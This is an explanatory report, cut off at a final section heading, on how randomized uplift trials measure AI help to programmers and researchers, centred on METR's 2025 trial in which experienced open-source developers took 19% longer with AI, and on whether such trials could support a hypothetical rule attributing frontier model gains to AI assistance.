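# Randomized trials of AI assistance as evidence of how much AI contributes to machine learning research

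## What an uplift trial measures and what an attribution rule would ask of it

An uplift trial assigns access to artificial intelligence (AI) at random and compares how people perform with and without it. The design comes from medicine, where researchers give a drug to a random selection of patients and withhold it from the others. Over the past few years, economists and computer scientists have used it to test how much large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, help programmers, lawyers, customer service staff and academics. Researchers have also used it to test whether AI helps novices in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 77 of 153 beginners access to language models for eight weeks of laboratory work. Of those 77, 4 finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76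 who had only the ordinary internet.

Machine learning research, the work of designing, training and testing AI models, is unusual because its product is also one of its tools. Frontier companies, which train some of the most capable models in existence, use their own models to write code and run experiments. If that help makes the next model arrive sooner, and the next model helps more, progress could become self-reinforcing. A government worried about this might want to slow only the part of progress that comes from AI. When a company presented a new model much better than its last one, the regulator would face the awkward question of how much of the gain would have come without AI help.

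When METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, tested Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, one of the two claims it tried to assess was that AI had already dramatically accelerated research and development at Anthropic while the company was building the model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal evidence in more depth. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, which left researchers at both organizations quite uncertain. A randomized experiment is appealing by comparison because it produces a number that outsiders can check.

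An attribution rule restricts or penalizes a model's capability gain according to how much of it the regulator credits to AI assistance. It might allow a model that improved because the company bought more chips and hired more people, but restrict an equally good one that improved mostly through AI-run research. No published law or company policy appears to use uplift trials for this purpose, so the rule is hypothetical. It would depend on the attributable share, the fraction of a capability gain that would not have occurred in the same period without AI assistance.

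Because of the words "in the same period", an improvement that unaided researchers would have reached a few months after the period ended still counts as attributable to AI. The shares attributable to AI, hardware and staff also need not add up to one. If an improvement needed both new chips and a training method that AI discovered, taking away either would have prevented it, so the whole gain is attributable to the chips and the whole gain is also attributable to the AI.

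### Two outcomes, one of them always missing

The definition of the attributable share depends on what would have happened if the AI, or the newer AI, had not been available. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (Athey and Imbens, 2016) sets out the usual way to reason about such counterfactuals. Every task has two potential outcomes, such as the hours it would take with AI and the hours it would take without. The effect of AI on that task is the difference between them, or their ratio. But only one of the two ever happens, which statisticians call the "fundamental problem of causal inference". A programmer who has fixed a bug with AI cannot then fix it for the first time without AI, and repeating the work does not help because the programmer already knows the answer.

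To see how random assignment gets around it, imagine four programming tasks for which someone knew both numbers, as nobody ever does.

| Task | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| B | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| C | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| D | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| Average | 5 | 4 | −1 |

A real experimenter sees only one of the two times in each row. If the programmers choose when to use AI, they may well use it only for the big jobs, C and D. Those jobs then take five hours on average, while A and B, done by hand, take three. AI therefore appears to add two hours to a task when it actually saves one.

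If chance picks which two of the four tasks get AI, there are six possible pairs, with estimated effects of −4, −2, −1, −1, 0 and +2 hours. Four of these estimates are wrong, two of them by 3 hours. But their average is −1, the true effect, because a random draw is as likely to put the hard tasks in one group as in the other. Athey and Imbens prove more generally that if all the potential outcomes are fixed and only the assignment varies, the difference between the two group averages is right on average, however the tasks differ.

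The method estimates only an average effect across tasks. The experimenter could not use it to tell whether AI made task A slower, because that would require knowing how long task A takes both with and without AI.

### Time changes, speed-up factors and confidence intervals

Most trials with programmers measure time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a METR trial whose participants took 19% longer when they were free to use AI, divided the expected completion time with AI allowed by the expected time with AI disallowed and subtracted one. That gives the time change, the percentage by which AI access lengthens (+) or shortens (−) a task. Discussions of AI progress more often use the speed-up factor, which turns the fraction over:

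time change = (time with AI ÷ time without AI) − 1

speed-up factor = time without AI ÷ time with AI = 1 ÷ (1 + time change)

A factor of 1 means no effect, and 2 means twice as fast. Tasks that take 19% longer have a factor of 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84. Tasks that take 20% less time have a factor of 1 ÷ 0.80, or 1.25. The four imaginary tasks also have a factor of 1.25, because their average time fell from five hours to four.

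The two scales are easy to mix up. "A 20% speed-up" could mean 20% less time (a factor of 1.25) or 20% more work per hour (a factor of 1.2). Becker and colleagues concede in a footnote that they use the word loosely, since speed is a rate and they measured time. The gap between the two readings is small for small effects but grows quickly as effects get larger. Raising the time saved from 50% to 75% doubles the factor from 2 to 4, and raising it from 90% to 95% doubles the factor from 10 to 20. If a rule's threshold is written as a factor, an error of a few percentage points in measured time could therefore determine whether the threshold is met once AI does most of the work.

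Any single trial is one of many that chance could have produced, like one of the six pairs above. Researchers therefore report a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes compatible with the data. At the usual 95% level, the interval would contain the true effect in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the experiment. In a follow-up to its 2025 trial, METR (2026) estimated a change in task time of −18% for developers who had returned from the original study, with an interval from −38% to +9%. This is a speedup factor of 1.22, with a range from 1.61 down to 0.92. The data are compatible with AI making these developers anywhere from slightly slower to more than 50% faster.

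Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many tasks. The interval accounts only for chance variation. If the people who gain most from AI decline to take part, it can be narrow and still miss the true average effect.

### The comparison condition

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift trials and found wide variation in the tools and help available to comparison groups working "without AI." Some studies left participants with basic internet search, while others gave them human experts or alternative software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete long before they had AI coding assistants, so any measured benefit is relative to some earlier tool. To define "without AI" in their own trial, Becker and colleagues banned code completion that ran on language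 models but permitted search engines, some of which use AI behind the scenes.

Some trials compare one AI with another. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned each participant either the newer model Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model). People with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with the older one reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

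That number compares one model with another. To compare the newer model with no AI at all, one would have to multiply the number by the older model's uplift over unaided work on the same task. If that uplift were 1.5, for illustration, the total would be 2.7. An attribution rule would have to specify which comparison counts, because the share of a gain attributed to AI depends on whether the baseline is work without any language model or work without this year's models.

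### Tasks, people, teams and companies

An experimenter also has to decide what to randomize. Becker and colleagues had 16 developers list 246 real tasks from their own software projects, then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Every developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill largely cancelled out and a small group could yield a usable estimate. But because the tasks are listed before they are randomized, a trial of this kind cannot capture projects that people would take on only because they have AI. It is also poorly suited to showing how months of steady AI use change someone's habits, since the same person keeps switching between conditions.

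Randomizing people means that each participant works either with or without AI throughout, which allows time for habits to form. It also avoids a problem METR ran into, where developers held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. But, as METR notes, it worsens selection bias in who agrees to take part, and it has less statistical power. Power falls because some programmers are several times as fast as others, and those differences add noise to the comparison.

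Both designs assume that giving AI to one unit has no effect on the results of another. Athey and Imbens call this unrealistic in many settings. In a classroom, for example, teaching some children changes what their classmates learn. Researchers on the same project also share code, review each other's work and pass on tricks. The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed worried about such spillovers and about cheating by people in the comparison group, who can usually get access to a chatbot, whereas patients in a drug trial can seldom get the drug.

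One remedy is to randomly assign whole teams, rather than single tasks, to work with or without AI. Unlike a task-level trial, this could show whether faster coding speeds up the project or just lengthens the queue for review. But the effective sample would be much smaller, since ten teams of ten people can be closer to ten observations than to a hundred.

An attribution rule would apply to companies, and there are too few frontier companies for a randomized trial to give strong evidence. Suppose six of them agreed to an experiment, which is hard to imagine, and three were chosen at random to go without AI for a year. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so even the clearest possible result, in which all three companies that kept AI outpaced all three that lost it, would occur by luck one time in 20. The companies would also keep hiring each other's staff and copying each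 other's methods, so the two groups would not be independent.

### Being offered AI and using it

Most uplift trials randomly assign permission to use AI and let participants choose whether to use it. Becker and colleagues told developers that they didn't have to use AI when it was allowed. In the screen recordings that the researchers labelled, developers used no AI in 16.4% of the cases where it was allowed.

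The safe comparison is between the groups as randomized, including the people who ignored the offer. Sorting tasks afterwards by whether anyone used AI would bring back the problem of the big jobs C and D, because people choose when to use it. Researchers can still estimate the effect of use if they assume that the offer changes nothing on tasks where people don't use AI, and that nobody in the comparison group uses it. Under those assumptions, if the offer saves an average of 20 minutes per task and people use AI on 80% of tasks, AI saves an average of 25 minutes on the tasks where they use it.

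A regulator comparing a company that has AI with the same company without it is asking about access, so the effect of being offered AI is probably a closer match than the effect of using it. However, the trial measured that effect on people who were free not to use the tool, and about one time in six they didn't. At a company that has built its routines around AI, being offered it and using it may be nearly the same thing.

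### From one task to one model

Even if a trial avoids all these problems and produces a trustworthy speed-up factor, getting from that factor to a statement about a frontier model takes several more steps, and each needs its own evidence.

In an exploratory study of work records from seven of its technical staff, METR (2026) estimated that they completed tasks with the coding agent Claude Code between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have without it. The researcher who wrote the note believed the true productivity gain was substantially lower. Staff spend part of the week on other work, and they would not have bothered with some of these tasks before.

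The time AI saves also has to produce valuable work. Value uplift is the factor by which AI increases the value of a person's output, after they change which tasks they do in response to it. METR (2026) showed that, under some simplifying assumptions, value uplift is at least the uplift on the tasks people did before they had AI and at most the uplift on the tasks they do now. A trial that fixes its task list in advance therefore tends to understate the benefit, while measuring uplift on the tasks people currently do with AI tends to overstate it.

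More valuable work by individuals then has to lead to faster progress by the organization. That progress also depends on other inputs, above all the computing power used to run experiments and train models. A researcher who writes an experiment in half the time may still wait just as long for it to run. METR's February update accordingly describes developer productivity as an input to the acceleration of AI research.

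The last step is to apply an average effect to a single case. Paskov and colleagues observe that an uplift trial estimates the effect of a specific model, for a specific population, on a specific task, at one point in time, while the people who use the results usually want to know something broader. A regulator would also need to look beyond the trial's task, but would be asking about one company and one model whose development is already over. Athey and Imbens give the example of a merger. No randomized experiment can establish how a particular firm would have fared had it not merged, because there is only one such firm and it did merge. A trial can supply an average effect for the regulator's calculation, but estimating how that one model would have developed without AI assistance requires assumptions about how research turns into capability.

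## The 2025 trial in which experienced developers were slower with AI

When METR designed its first uplift trial, most published experiments had found that AI made programmers faster. But many had used short artificial exercises, and others had counted lines of code or finished tasks, which can go up without anyone getting more done. In METR's trial, published in July 2025, Becker and colleagues set out to measure how AI affected skilled developers on work they would have done anyway. In its recruitment notice, METR also said it wanted to know when models might greatly speed up AI research and create a feedback loop.

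The researchers found developers through professional contacts, online forums and messages to active contributors on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Fifty-one people filled in an interest survey, and the published results cover 16 of them. On average, these developers had worked on their projects for five years and made 1,500 changes to them. The projects were open source, meaning anyone can read the code and propose changes, and averaged 1.1 million lines of code and about ten years of history. They included the main compiler for the programming language Haskell and jsdom, which imitates a web browser.

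At least 40 of the 246 tasks came from machine learning libraries such as scikit-learn and Hugging Face's transformers. These tasks usually involved fixing bugs and adding features, not running experiments on models. The trial therefore measured engineering that machine learning research depends on, but not the research itself.

### From a to-do list to a measured time

Each developer started by listing at least ten real tasks that the project needed, splitting big ones into pieces of about two hours or less where possible. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. Later in the trial, they also rated how familiar they were with that type of task.

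METR then flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether AI was allowed. It randomized 25 early tasks differently, and leaving those out changes the result by one percentage point. Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

The developers did the tasks in any order they liked, usually recording their screens. METR gave most of them Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI that can search a project, edit its files and run commands, and trained them to use it in a half-hour call. They mostly used it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models for programming at the time, but they could also choose other tools.

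Developers submitted each finished task to the project as a pull request, a proposed change that another contributor typically checks before it becomes part of the code. They then made any corrections the reviewer wanted and reported how many minutes they had actively worked before the review and how many after it. Time spent waiting for a reviewer did not count. The tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid developers $150 an hour.

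The developers fixed their task lists before they knew which tasks would get AI, so they could not divide the work differently in the two conditions. This matters because AI can change what counts as a task. A developer with AI might split one feature into three small pull requests, which would triple the number of finished tasks and reduce the time per task even if the feature was finished no sooner.

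Developers could still do more within a task, for example by writing extra tests because AI made them easier to write. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they had AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16), and more code is not necessarily more work done. The developers who said AI had led them to widen their tasks were also slowed down less than the others, and one would expect the opposite if extra work explained the slowdown.

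### How the 19% was calculated

In a simple comparison of average times, tasks with AI took 34% longer. However, random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the other group.

To correct for this, Becker and colleagues fitted a regression, a formula that estimates the effect of one factor while holding another constant:

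log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + ε

Here AI equals 1 if the developer was allowed to use AI and 0 otherwise, α is a constant, δ measures how closely actual times follow forecasts, and ε is the variation the formula doesn't explain. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so β corresponds to a change in time of e^β − 1, which is the same percentage for a twenty-minute task as for a four-hour one.

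The estimate of β was about 0.174, which corresponds to the 19% increase in time because e^0.174 is about 1.19. The reported interval implies a standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, of about 0.079. Values of β within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate range from 0.02 to 0.33, which corresponds to a time increase of 2% to 39%, or a speed-up factor of 0.98 to 0.72.

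The forecasts in this formula correct for the unlucky draw and reduce noise. Some tasks take ten times as long as others, and without a measure of difficulty those differences would hide an effect of 19%. The forecasts were far from perfect, but their correlation with actual times was about 0.6, so they account for a good part of the variation.

Adjusting for the developers' time estimates is safe because they made them before tasks were randomly assigned. Even if every developer underestimates by half, they do so for both groups. Adjusting for difficulty ratings made after the work would not be safe, because if struggling with the AI made a task feel harder, the adjustment would hide some of the slowdown.

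Converting β to a change in average time assumes that the unexplained variation in completion times is distributed the same way in both conditions. If AI usually makes little difference but occasionally causes a very long delay, average time rises by more than β suggests. Becker and colleagues found no sign of a problem in their checks, and their alternative formulas gave similar slowdowns.

### Everyone expected the opposite

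Before the results were in, METR asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict them. It told them about the projects, the trial's design and the developers' experience with AI tools, and offered most of them up to $50 for accuracy and the rest up to $100. It also collected forecasts from the developers, and at the end of the trial asked them how much AI had changed their working time.

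| Source | Time change | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | −39% | 1.64 |
| Machine learning experts' prediction | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast before the work | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate after the work | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

The fourth row is the most surprising because the developers gave that estimate after doing the work. Given the measured slowdown, a task that took 119 minutes with AI would have taken about 100 by hand. The developers' estimate implies they thought it would have taken about 149.

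The developers seem to have known which tasks suited AI better, though they were badly wrong about whether it helped overall. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had forecast the biggest time savings. On the other tasks, the less time they had expected to save, the more it slowed them down.

One possible reason is that people confuse effort with time. Some developers said that working with AI felt easier, although another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, perhaps because they valued something other than speed. Becker and colleagues list trading speed for ease among the explanations they could neither confirm nor rule out.

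An attribution rule based on what a company's staff believed would have credited AI with a speedup in this trial, when the measured effect was a slowdown. But a regulator could not use the trial's results to correct other surveys, because it compared belief with measurement for only one small group using one generation of tools. The size of the error, or even its direction, could be different elsewhere.

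### What the developers did with the time

Becker and colleagues paid people to label 143 hours of screen recordings, 29% of all hours worked, at a resolution of about ten seconds. They then removed recordings with cheating, long broken stretches or a large mismatch with the reported time, which left 84 hours covering 74 tasks.

With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. But they had to write prompts, wait for output (about 4% of their time) and review or clean it up (about 9%). They also spent somewhat more time idle. Newman (2025), a writer with early access to the study, suggests in *Not So Fast* that waiting for the AI may have broken their concentration.

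These recordings are better evidence of how developers lost time than of how much they lost. Newman learned from the researchers that many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing, because the labellers started with short videos, which took less work to label.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for why AI had not helped, using the recordings, surveys, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks.

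| Evidence that it contributed | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Some (5) | Over-optimism about AI; developers' familiarity with the code; large and complex projects; unreliable AI output; unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked |
| Unclear (10) | Overuse of AI because of the experiment; unrepresentative tasks; wider task scope; order of completion; who agreed to take part; trading speed for ease; poor first drafts; below-average skill with the tools; waiting for output; failure to get the best out of the models |
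| Evidence against (6) | Unfamiliar editor; cheating or not using AI; unfinished tasks; choice of time measure; choice of statistical method; outdated models |

Over-optimism is especially important in the first group because the developers were free to ignore the AI. Someone who judged it correctly would use it only where it saved time, so being allowed to use it could hardly slow them down. For the slowdown to be this large, the developers had to keep using the AI when it made them slower, and the gap between their estimates and the measured times suggests that they did.

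The AI had less to add because the developers already knew the code well. It slowed them more on the types of task they knew best, and less on those where they would otherwise have needed to look things up. One developer, who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code changes), thought AI had saved him three hours on one task. Another said no AI agent could do better than the dedicated maintainer of a very specialized part of the code.

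The size of the projects made things worse. Developers described the AI editing unrelated parts of a file or introducing as many errors as it fixed. Many of the requirements a change had to meet were also unwritten. For example, a maintainer might know that one odd-looking line keeps old data working, while the AI behaved more like a new contributor.

Finally, the output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code, and more than half often had to make major changes to it. One spent at least an hour trying to get AI to solve a problem before throwing the result away and writing the code by hand.

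In *Research Update* (2025), METR then gave 18 of the trial's tasks to an AI agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which worked alone. Its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. But when researchers reviewed 15 of its attempts by hand, none was good enough to merge without changes. Even attempts that passed the maintainers' tests usually lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had problems with documentation or formatting.

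The researchers estimated very roughly that an average attempt needed 42 minutes of repairs, whereas the maintainers had taken 1.3 hours to do the whole task. The difference may overstate how much time a developer in the trial could have saved, because the researchers made the estimate by comparing each attempt with the maintainer's finished solution. A developer in the trial had no such solution and first had to work out what was wrong.

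The five explanations are plausible together, but the trial does not establish how much each contributed. It was barely large enough to detect the overall slowdown, and too small to compare small groups of tasks reliably. For instance, the slowdown was 42% among developers who finished every task assigned to the no-AI condition, but 21% among those who finished every task in both conditions. Becker and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative.

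### Was the slowdown real?

The trial had only 16 developers, and each developer's tasks may tend to turn out alike, so the 246 tasks may provide less evidence than 246 independent ones would. Becker and colleagues recalculated the interval in ways that allow for this. Grouping tasks by developer gave similar results, while repeatedly resampling both developers and tasks gave a somewhat wider interval. The main interval starts at +2%, so it would not need to widen much to include no effect.

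Computer scientist Ben Recht, in *Are developers finally out of a job* (2025), objects to the sample size and to the regression's assumption that AI has the same percentage effect on everyone. He also notes that developers chose the order of their tasks after the coin flip. If they did the no-AI tasks while fresh and saved the AI tasks for when they were tired, AI would look worse than it was. One task could also affect the next, because people learn a new tool as they go.

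The assumption of a common effect seems the lesser problem. About a quarter of the developers were faster with AI, so the effect clearly varied, but because of random assignment β still estimates an average effect across their tasks. Recht would rather compare average times directly, which gives a larger slowdown of 34%.

The order in which developers did their tasks is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the slowdown. No developer reported saving AI tasks for when they were tired, but Becker and colleagues did not see everyone's full working day and concede that they cannot rule this out. They did check whether learning to use the AI affected the result, and leaving out up to the first eight AI tasks that each developer completed made little difference.

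That check is also relevant to the most common objection, that the developers did not know how to use the tools. Only 44% of them had used Cursor before. The programmer Simon Willison argued on his blog that AI-assisted programming is hard to learn and that the trial had mainly measured people who were still early in learning it. Nate Rush, replying for Becker and colleagues, said that earlier trials had found speed-ups among developers with similar or less experience with their tools. Over 90% of the participants had also prompted language models before, which outside reviewers had considered the main skill.

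Some participants already had experience with AI. Philipp Burckhardt, who works on the mathematics library stdlib, recalls in *Using AI in the development of stdlib* being part of the private test of OpenAI's API in 2020.

There is little evidence on heavier users of Cursor. The one developer recorded as having more than 50 hours of experience with it was about 25% faster with AI, which many readers took as a sign that practice helps. After publication, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and with his tasks added, the speed-up in the experienced group fell to roughly zero. Rush accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to develop, which the trial could not test.

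He also pointed out a problem with using such trials to establish a counterfactual. Developers who rely on AI for long enough may get worse at working without it. The measured speed-up would then rise even if AI had become no more useful, because their work without AI would take longer.

The developers reported their own times and might have misreported them. But for tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on video length and 24% based on reported times. The data on times after review are weaker. METR began collecting them only halfway through the trial, according to CMU Statistics' *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, a student exercise based on the public dataset. For 27 tasks that nobody had reviewed by the end, Becker and colleagues filled in the average for the condition. As an extreme alternative, they filled in an hour for one condition and zero for the other,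 which gave a slowdown of 14% or 23%, depending on which condition got the hour.

The developers were paid by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly. This would have biased the comparison only if it slowed them more with AI than without. Becker and colleagues had considered a bonus for each finished task, but thought it would tempt developers to split up their work or lower their standards.

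A bigger worry is that the developers knew they were in an AI experiment. They might have tried especially hard on the tasks they did by hand, to outdo the AI. Newman argues that this effect should have faded as the novelty wore off, but the slowdown persisted. They might also have used AI more than they normally would. By Newman's count, developers who said they had used AI as normal accounted for only 70 tasks, compared with 119 for those who said they were experimenting with it and 57 for those who said they used it as much as possible. So more than 70% of the tasks came from people who described their own use of AI as unusual. According to Newman, the normal users were slowed down less, but they were not sped up.

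None of these problems looks big enough to have hidden savings of nearly 40%, which the experts had predicted, but some could plausibly have made a small effect, or none, look like a 19% slowdown.

### Two participants' accounts

Ruben Bloom took part as a developer of LessWrong, an open-source discussion site, and published his reaction soon after the results came out. In Bloom (2025), *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, he describes losing much of the benefit of AI to distraction. While a prompt was running, he would look at social media and stay there long after the answer had arrived. He adds that he was more conscientious during the trial. He also spent time repeatedly correcting the same small violations of his project's coding conventions, some of which he could have prevented by writing standing instructions for the AI.

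Bloom's choice of tasks is more of a problem for the estimate. He did not submit work that felt important or daunting, because he might have been assigned to do it without AI. He also left out large, open-ended projects, because well-defined tasks seemed to fit the trial better. AI might have saved him more time on the work he left out.

METR's estimate for Bloom alone ranged from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speed-up. Each person did around 15 tasks, too few to show much about any individual. Bloom thought it plausible that AI had slowed him down in early 2025, and he said the result had made him less confident in his impression that it was speeding him up now.

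Quentin Anthony, one of the 16 developers, finished his tasks in 38% less time with AI. In The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025), he attributes the others' slowdown to how they approached the tools, which he thinks developers treat as a "magic bullet," rather than to any lack of skill. He may be right, but four of the developers were faster with AI and the estimate for each is very uncertain, so some of his speedup could also be luck.

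### How far the result travels

Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speed-ups from AI on small new projects or in code the developer does not know, and they did not claim that AI slows down programmers in general. METR (2025) later explained that it had worried readers would conclude that AI tools were useless, particularly because it had recently published research in which AI systems completed tasks that take people an hour or two.

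*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a 2026 reanalysis, estimates how well the trial's result generalizes. Trials of the same treatment often differ by more than chance would explain, because they involve different people and conditions. One trial cannot show how large those differences are, so the reanalysis takes a range of plausible values from collections of medical and economic experiments. The estimate for METR's own trial barely changes. But the probability that AI slows people down on average across such studies is only 66% to 79%, and a repeat of the trial could plausibly find anything from 55% less time with AI to 193% more. These figures depend heavily on the assumed range, and programming trials may not vary as medical ones do. Still, the interval for a prediction about other developers should be much wider than METR's own.

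The result could shift in either direction at a frontier company. Its engineers may also know their code well and work in large systems, which would make a slowdown more likely with the same tools. But, as Newman points out, some of their work consists of small training experiments, which suit AI better, and they may be better at using their own models.

The AI tools are the part of the trial that has dated fastest. The developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before Claude Opus 4 came out. They mostly worked on one task at a time and typically had the models write no more than a few thousand tokens (word fragments). Bloom wrote that models had improved so much since he took part that he found it much harder to believe they were still slowing him down. He warned that it would be a mistake to cite the result as current three months later. By February 2026, METR thought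 developers were probably getting more speed from AI than they had in early 2025, although its second trial provided only very weak evidence of how much more.

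## Why other trials found speed-ups

The best-known trials that found speed-ups tested older and weaker AI than METR did, so better tools cannot explain the difference in results. Those trials also differed from METR's in what they measured, who took part and what tasks they used.

### Two set tasks

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues reported the largest and most quoted effect. In May and June 2022, they hired 95 freelance programmers through the website Upwork and asked each to write the same web server in JavaScript. A random 45 got GitHub Copilot, which suggested lines of code and whole functions as they typed. The other 50 could use anything except Copilot, including internet search.

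The toy server had to read a request for a page and return the right text, but it never had to handle a real network connection. Participants finished when their code passed 12 automated tests, which they could see from the start. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, which is 56% less time, or a speed-up factor of 2.26. The confidence interval runs from 21% to 89% less time, or factors from about 1.3 to 9.

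These averages leave out everyone who did not finish, which was 10 people with Copilot and 15 without. The programmers also had an unusual incentive to hurry, because their pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. Nobody assessed the quality of the code beyond the tests. Afterwards, both groups underestimated the productivity gain from Copilot, putting it at 35% on average, whereas METR's developers believed AI had sped them up when it had not.

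In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues built on that task to design one closer to normal work at Google, their employer. They asked 96 Google engineers to make a fictional product record its messages in the company's storage system. The engineers had to edit ten files totalling 474 lines of code, then update the tests and get everything to run. Half of the engineers, chosen at random, had three AI features switched on. One completed code as they typed, one adapted code they pasted in, and one wrote code from instructions in English.

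Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes taken by engineers without it. The better-known figure of 21% comes from a regression that adjusts for seniority, daily hours of coding and previous use of AI. The interval for that estimate runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so it narrowly includes no effect. However, a simpler test without the adjustments found a statistically significant difference.

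Paradis and colleagues think their estimate is smaller than the 56% mainly because full-time Google engineers are a different population from freelancers on Upwork. That may be right, but they also changed the task and the tools. The two intervals overlap, and a true speed-up factor of 1.5 would be compatible with both trials, so the true effects may differ less than the headline estimates do.

### Counting pull requests

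*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) covers months of ordinary work rather than a set task lasting an afternoon. It analyses experiments that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran in 2022 and 2023 to decide whether to adopt Copilot. Across 4,867 developers, using Copilot raised the number of pull requests each developer completed per week by 26%, with an interval from about 6% to 46%.

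The sample is less informative than its size suggests. The electronics company supplied 3,030 of the developers, but it gave all its teams access within about six weeks, which left little time to compare those with Copilot and those without. The company's estimate is therefore imprecise and gets only about 6% of the weight in the combined figure. Microsoft's 1,521 developers get about 64%, and Microsoft is the only company where the increase in pull requests was statistically significant. A second experiment at Accenture failed when layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Including its very noisy negative result lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

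The 26% increase is also an estimate for developers who took up Copilot when their company offered it, and many did not. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers who received the offer signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails five months later brought the figure to 42.5%. When everyone who got the offer is compared with everyone who did not, the increase at Microsoft and Accenture is just under 5% and could easily be due to chance. But low take-up in 2022 is a poor guide to the effect of AI at a company whose engineers use it all day.

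Counting output also brings back the problem that AI can change how developers divide their work. For example, a developer might spend 12 hours adding the same four features to a website, once by hand and once with AI.

| | By hand | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features added | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| Hours worked | 12 | 12 | 0% |
| Pull requests | 4 | 5 | +25% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 10 | 16 | +60% |
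| Lines of code added | 400 | 900 | +125% |

If a developer builds four website features with AI, they might submit one feature in two parts, commit after each AI suggestion and keep the comments and repetitive code that the AI wrote. The numbers of pull requests, commits and lines of code would all rise, even if the website were no better and took just as long to build. Random assignment does not remove this bias, because the AI itself causes the change in habits. Counts can also understate output. If AI led the developer to bundle all four features into one pull request, the number of pull requests would fall by 75%.

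Developers at Microsoft completed fewer than one pull request a week on average before the experiment, so a small change in how they divided their work could have produced an increase like the one found there. If those using Copilot had split about one in four pull requests into two, their count would have risen by a quarter without any extra work. Cui and colleagues argue that the size of pull requests stays fairly stable because each organization has its own conventions about how much belongs in one. They also found that reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the pull requests from Copilot users, so there is no sign that the extra ones were of poor quality. At Accenture, however, attempts to build the software failed more often with Copilot. Neither approval rates nor build failures measure how much work each pull request contained.

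### One feature, 18 lines or 10,788

Differences in output counts are easier to interpret when everyone has to build the same thing. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-phase experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small recipe website written in Java. AI users added 643 lines on average and the others 216, but the median AI user added 123 lines and the median non-user 166. AI users therefore look three times as productive by the average and less productive by the median. One AI user, who added 10,788 lines, accounts for much of the difference between the averages. About 90% of those lines were comments, tests and a large library for styling web pages, and another AI user added the same feature in 18 lines.

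The median completion time in the first phase was 30.7% shorter for AI users. People often cite this figure alongside the results of randomized trials, but that phase was not randomized. Participants used AI if they already liked working with it, and someone who likes it has probably found that it helps. But the AI group contained more beginners in Java, which would tend to make AI look worse. Roughly half of all participants took breaks or stopped partway, so many of the times are their own estimates.

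In the randomized second phase, another 75 people each extended someone else's finished code without AI. This tested the objection that trials with set tasks might miss later delays if AI produces code that is harder for the next person to work with. The median time was 136 minutes for people who inherited code from AI users and 173 minutes for the rest, but the interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for those who inherited AI users' code. Borg and colleagues had wanted at least 128 people in this phase, and with 75 they could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the people who wrote the original code had chosen whether to use AI.

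A set task keeps people from looking faster just because they divide their work differently, but it makes the work less realistic. Someone has already decided what to build, the job is small enough to finish in a sitting or two, and there are usually tests to show when it is done. At work, developers spend much of their time deciding what to build and whether it is good enough. Getting started can also take up an unusually large part of a short task. In comments on the recipe website task, participants mentioned trouble setting up the project 25 times, and only one of those comments came from an AI user. An engineer who has worked on the same system for years rarely has to set it up. METR's trial falls between the two designs because it used real tasks from a list fixed in advance.

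### Does experience explain the disagreement?

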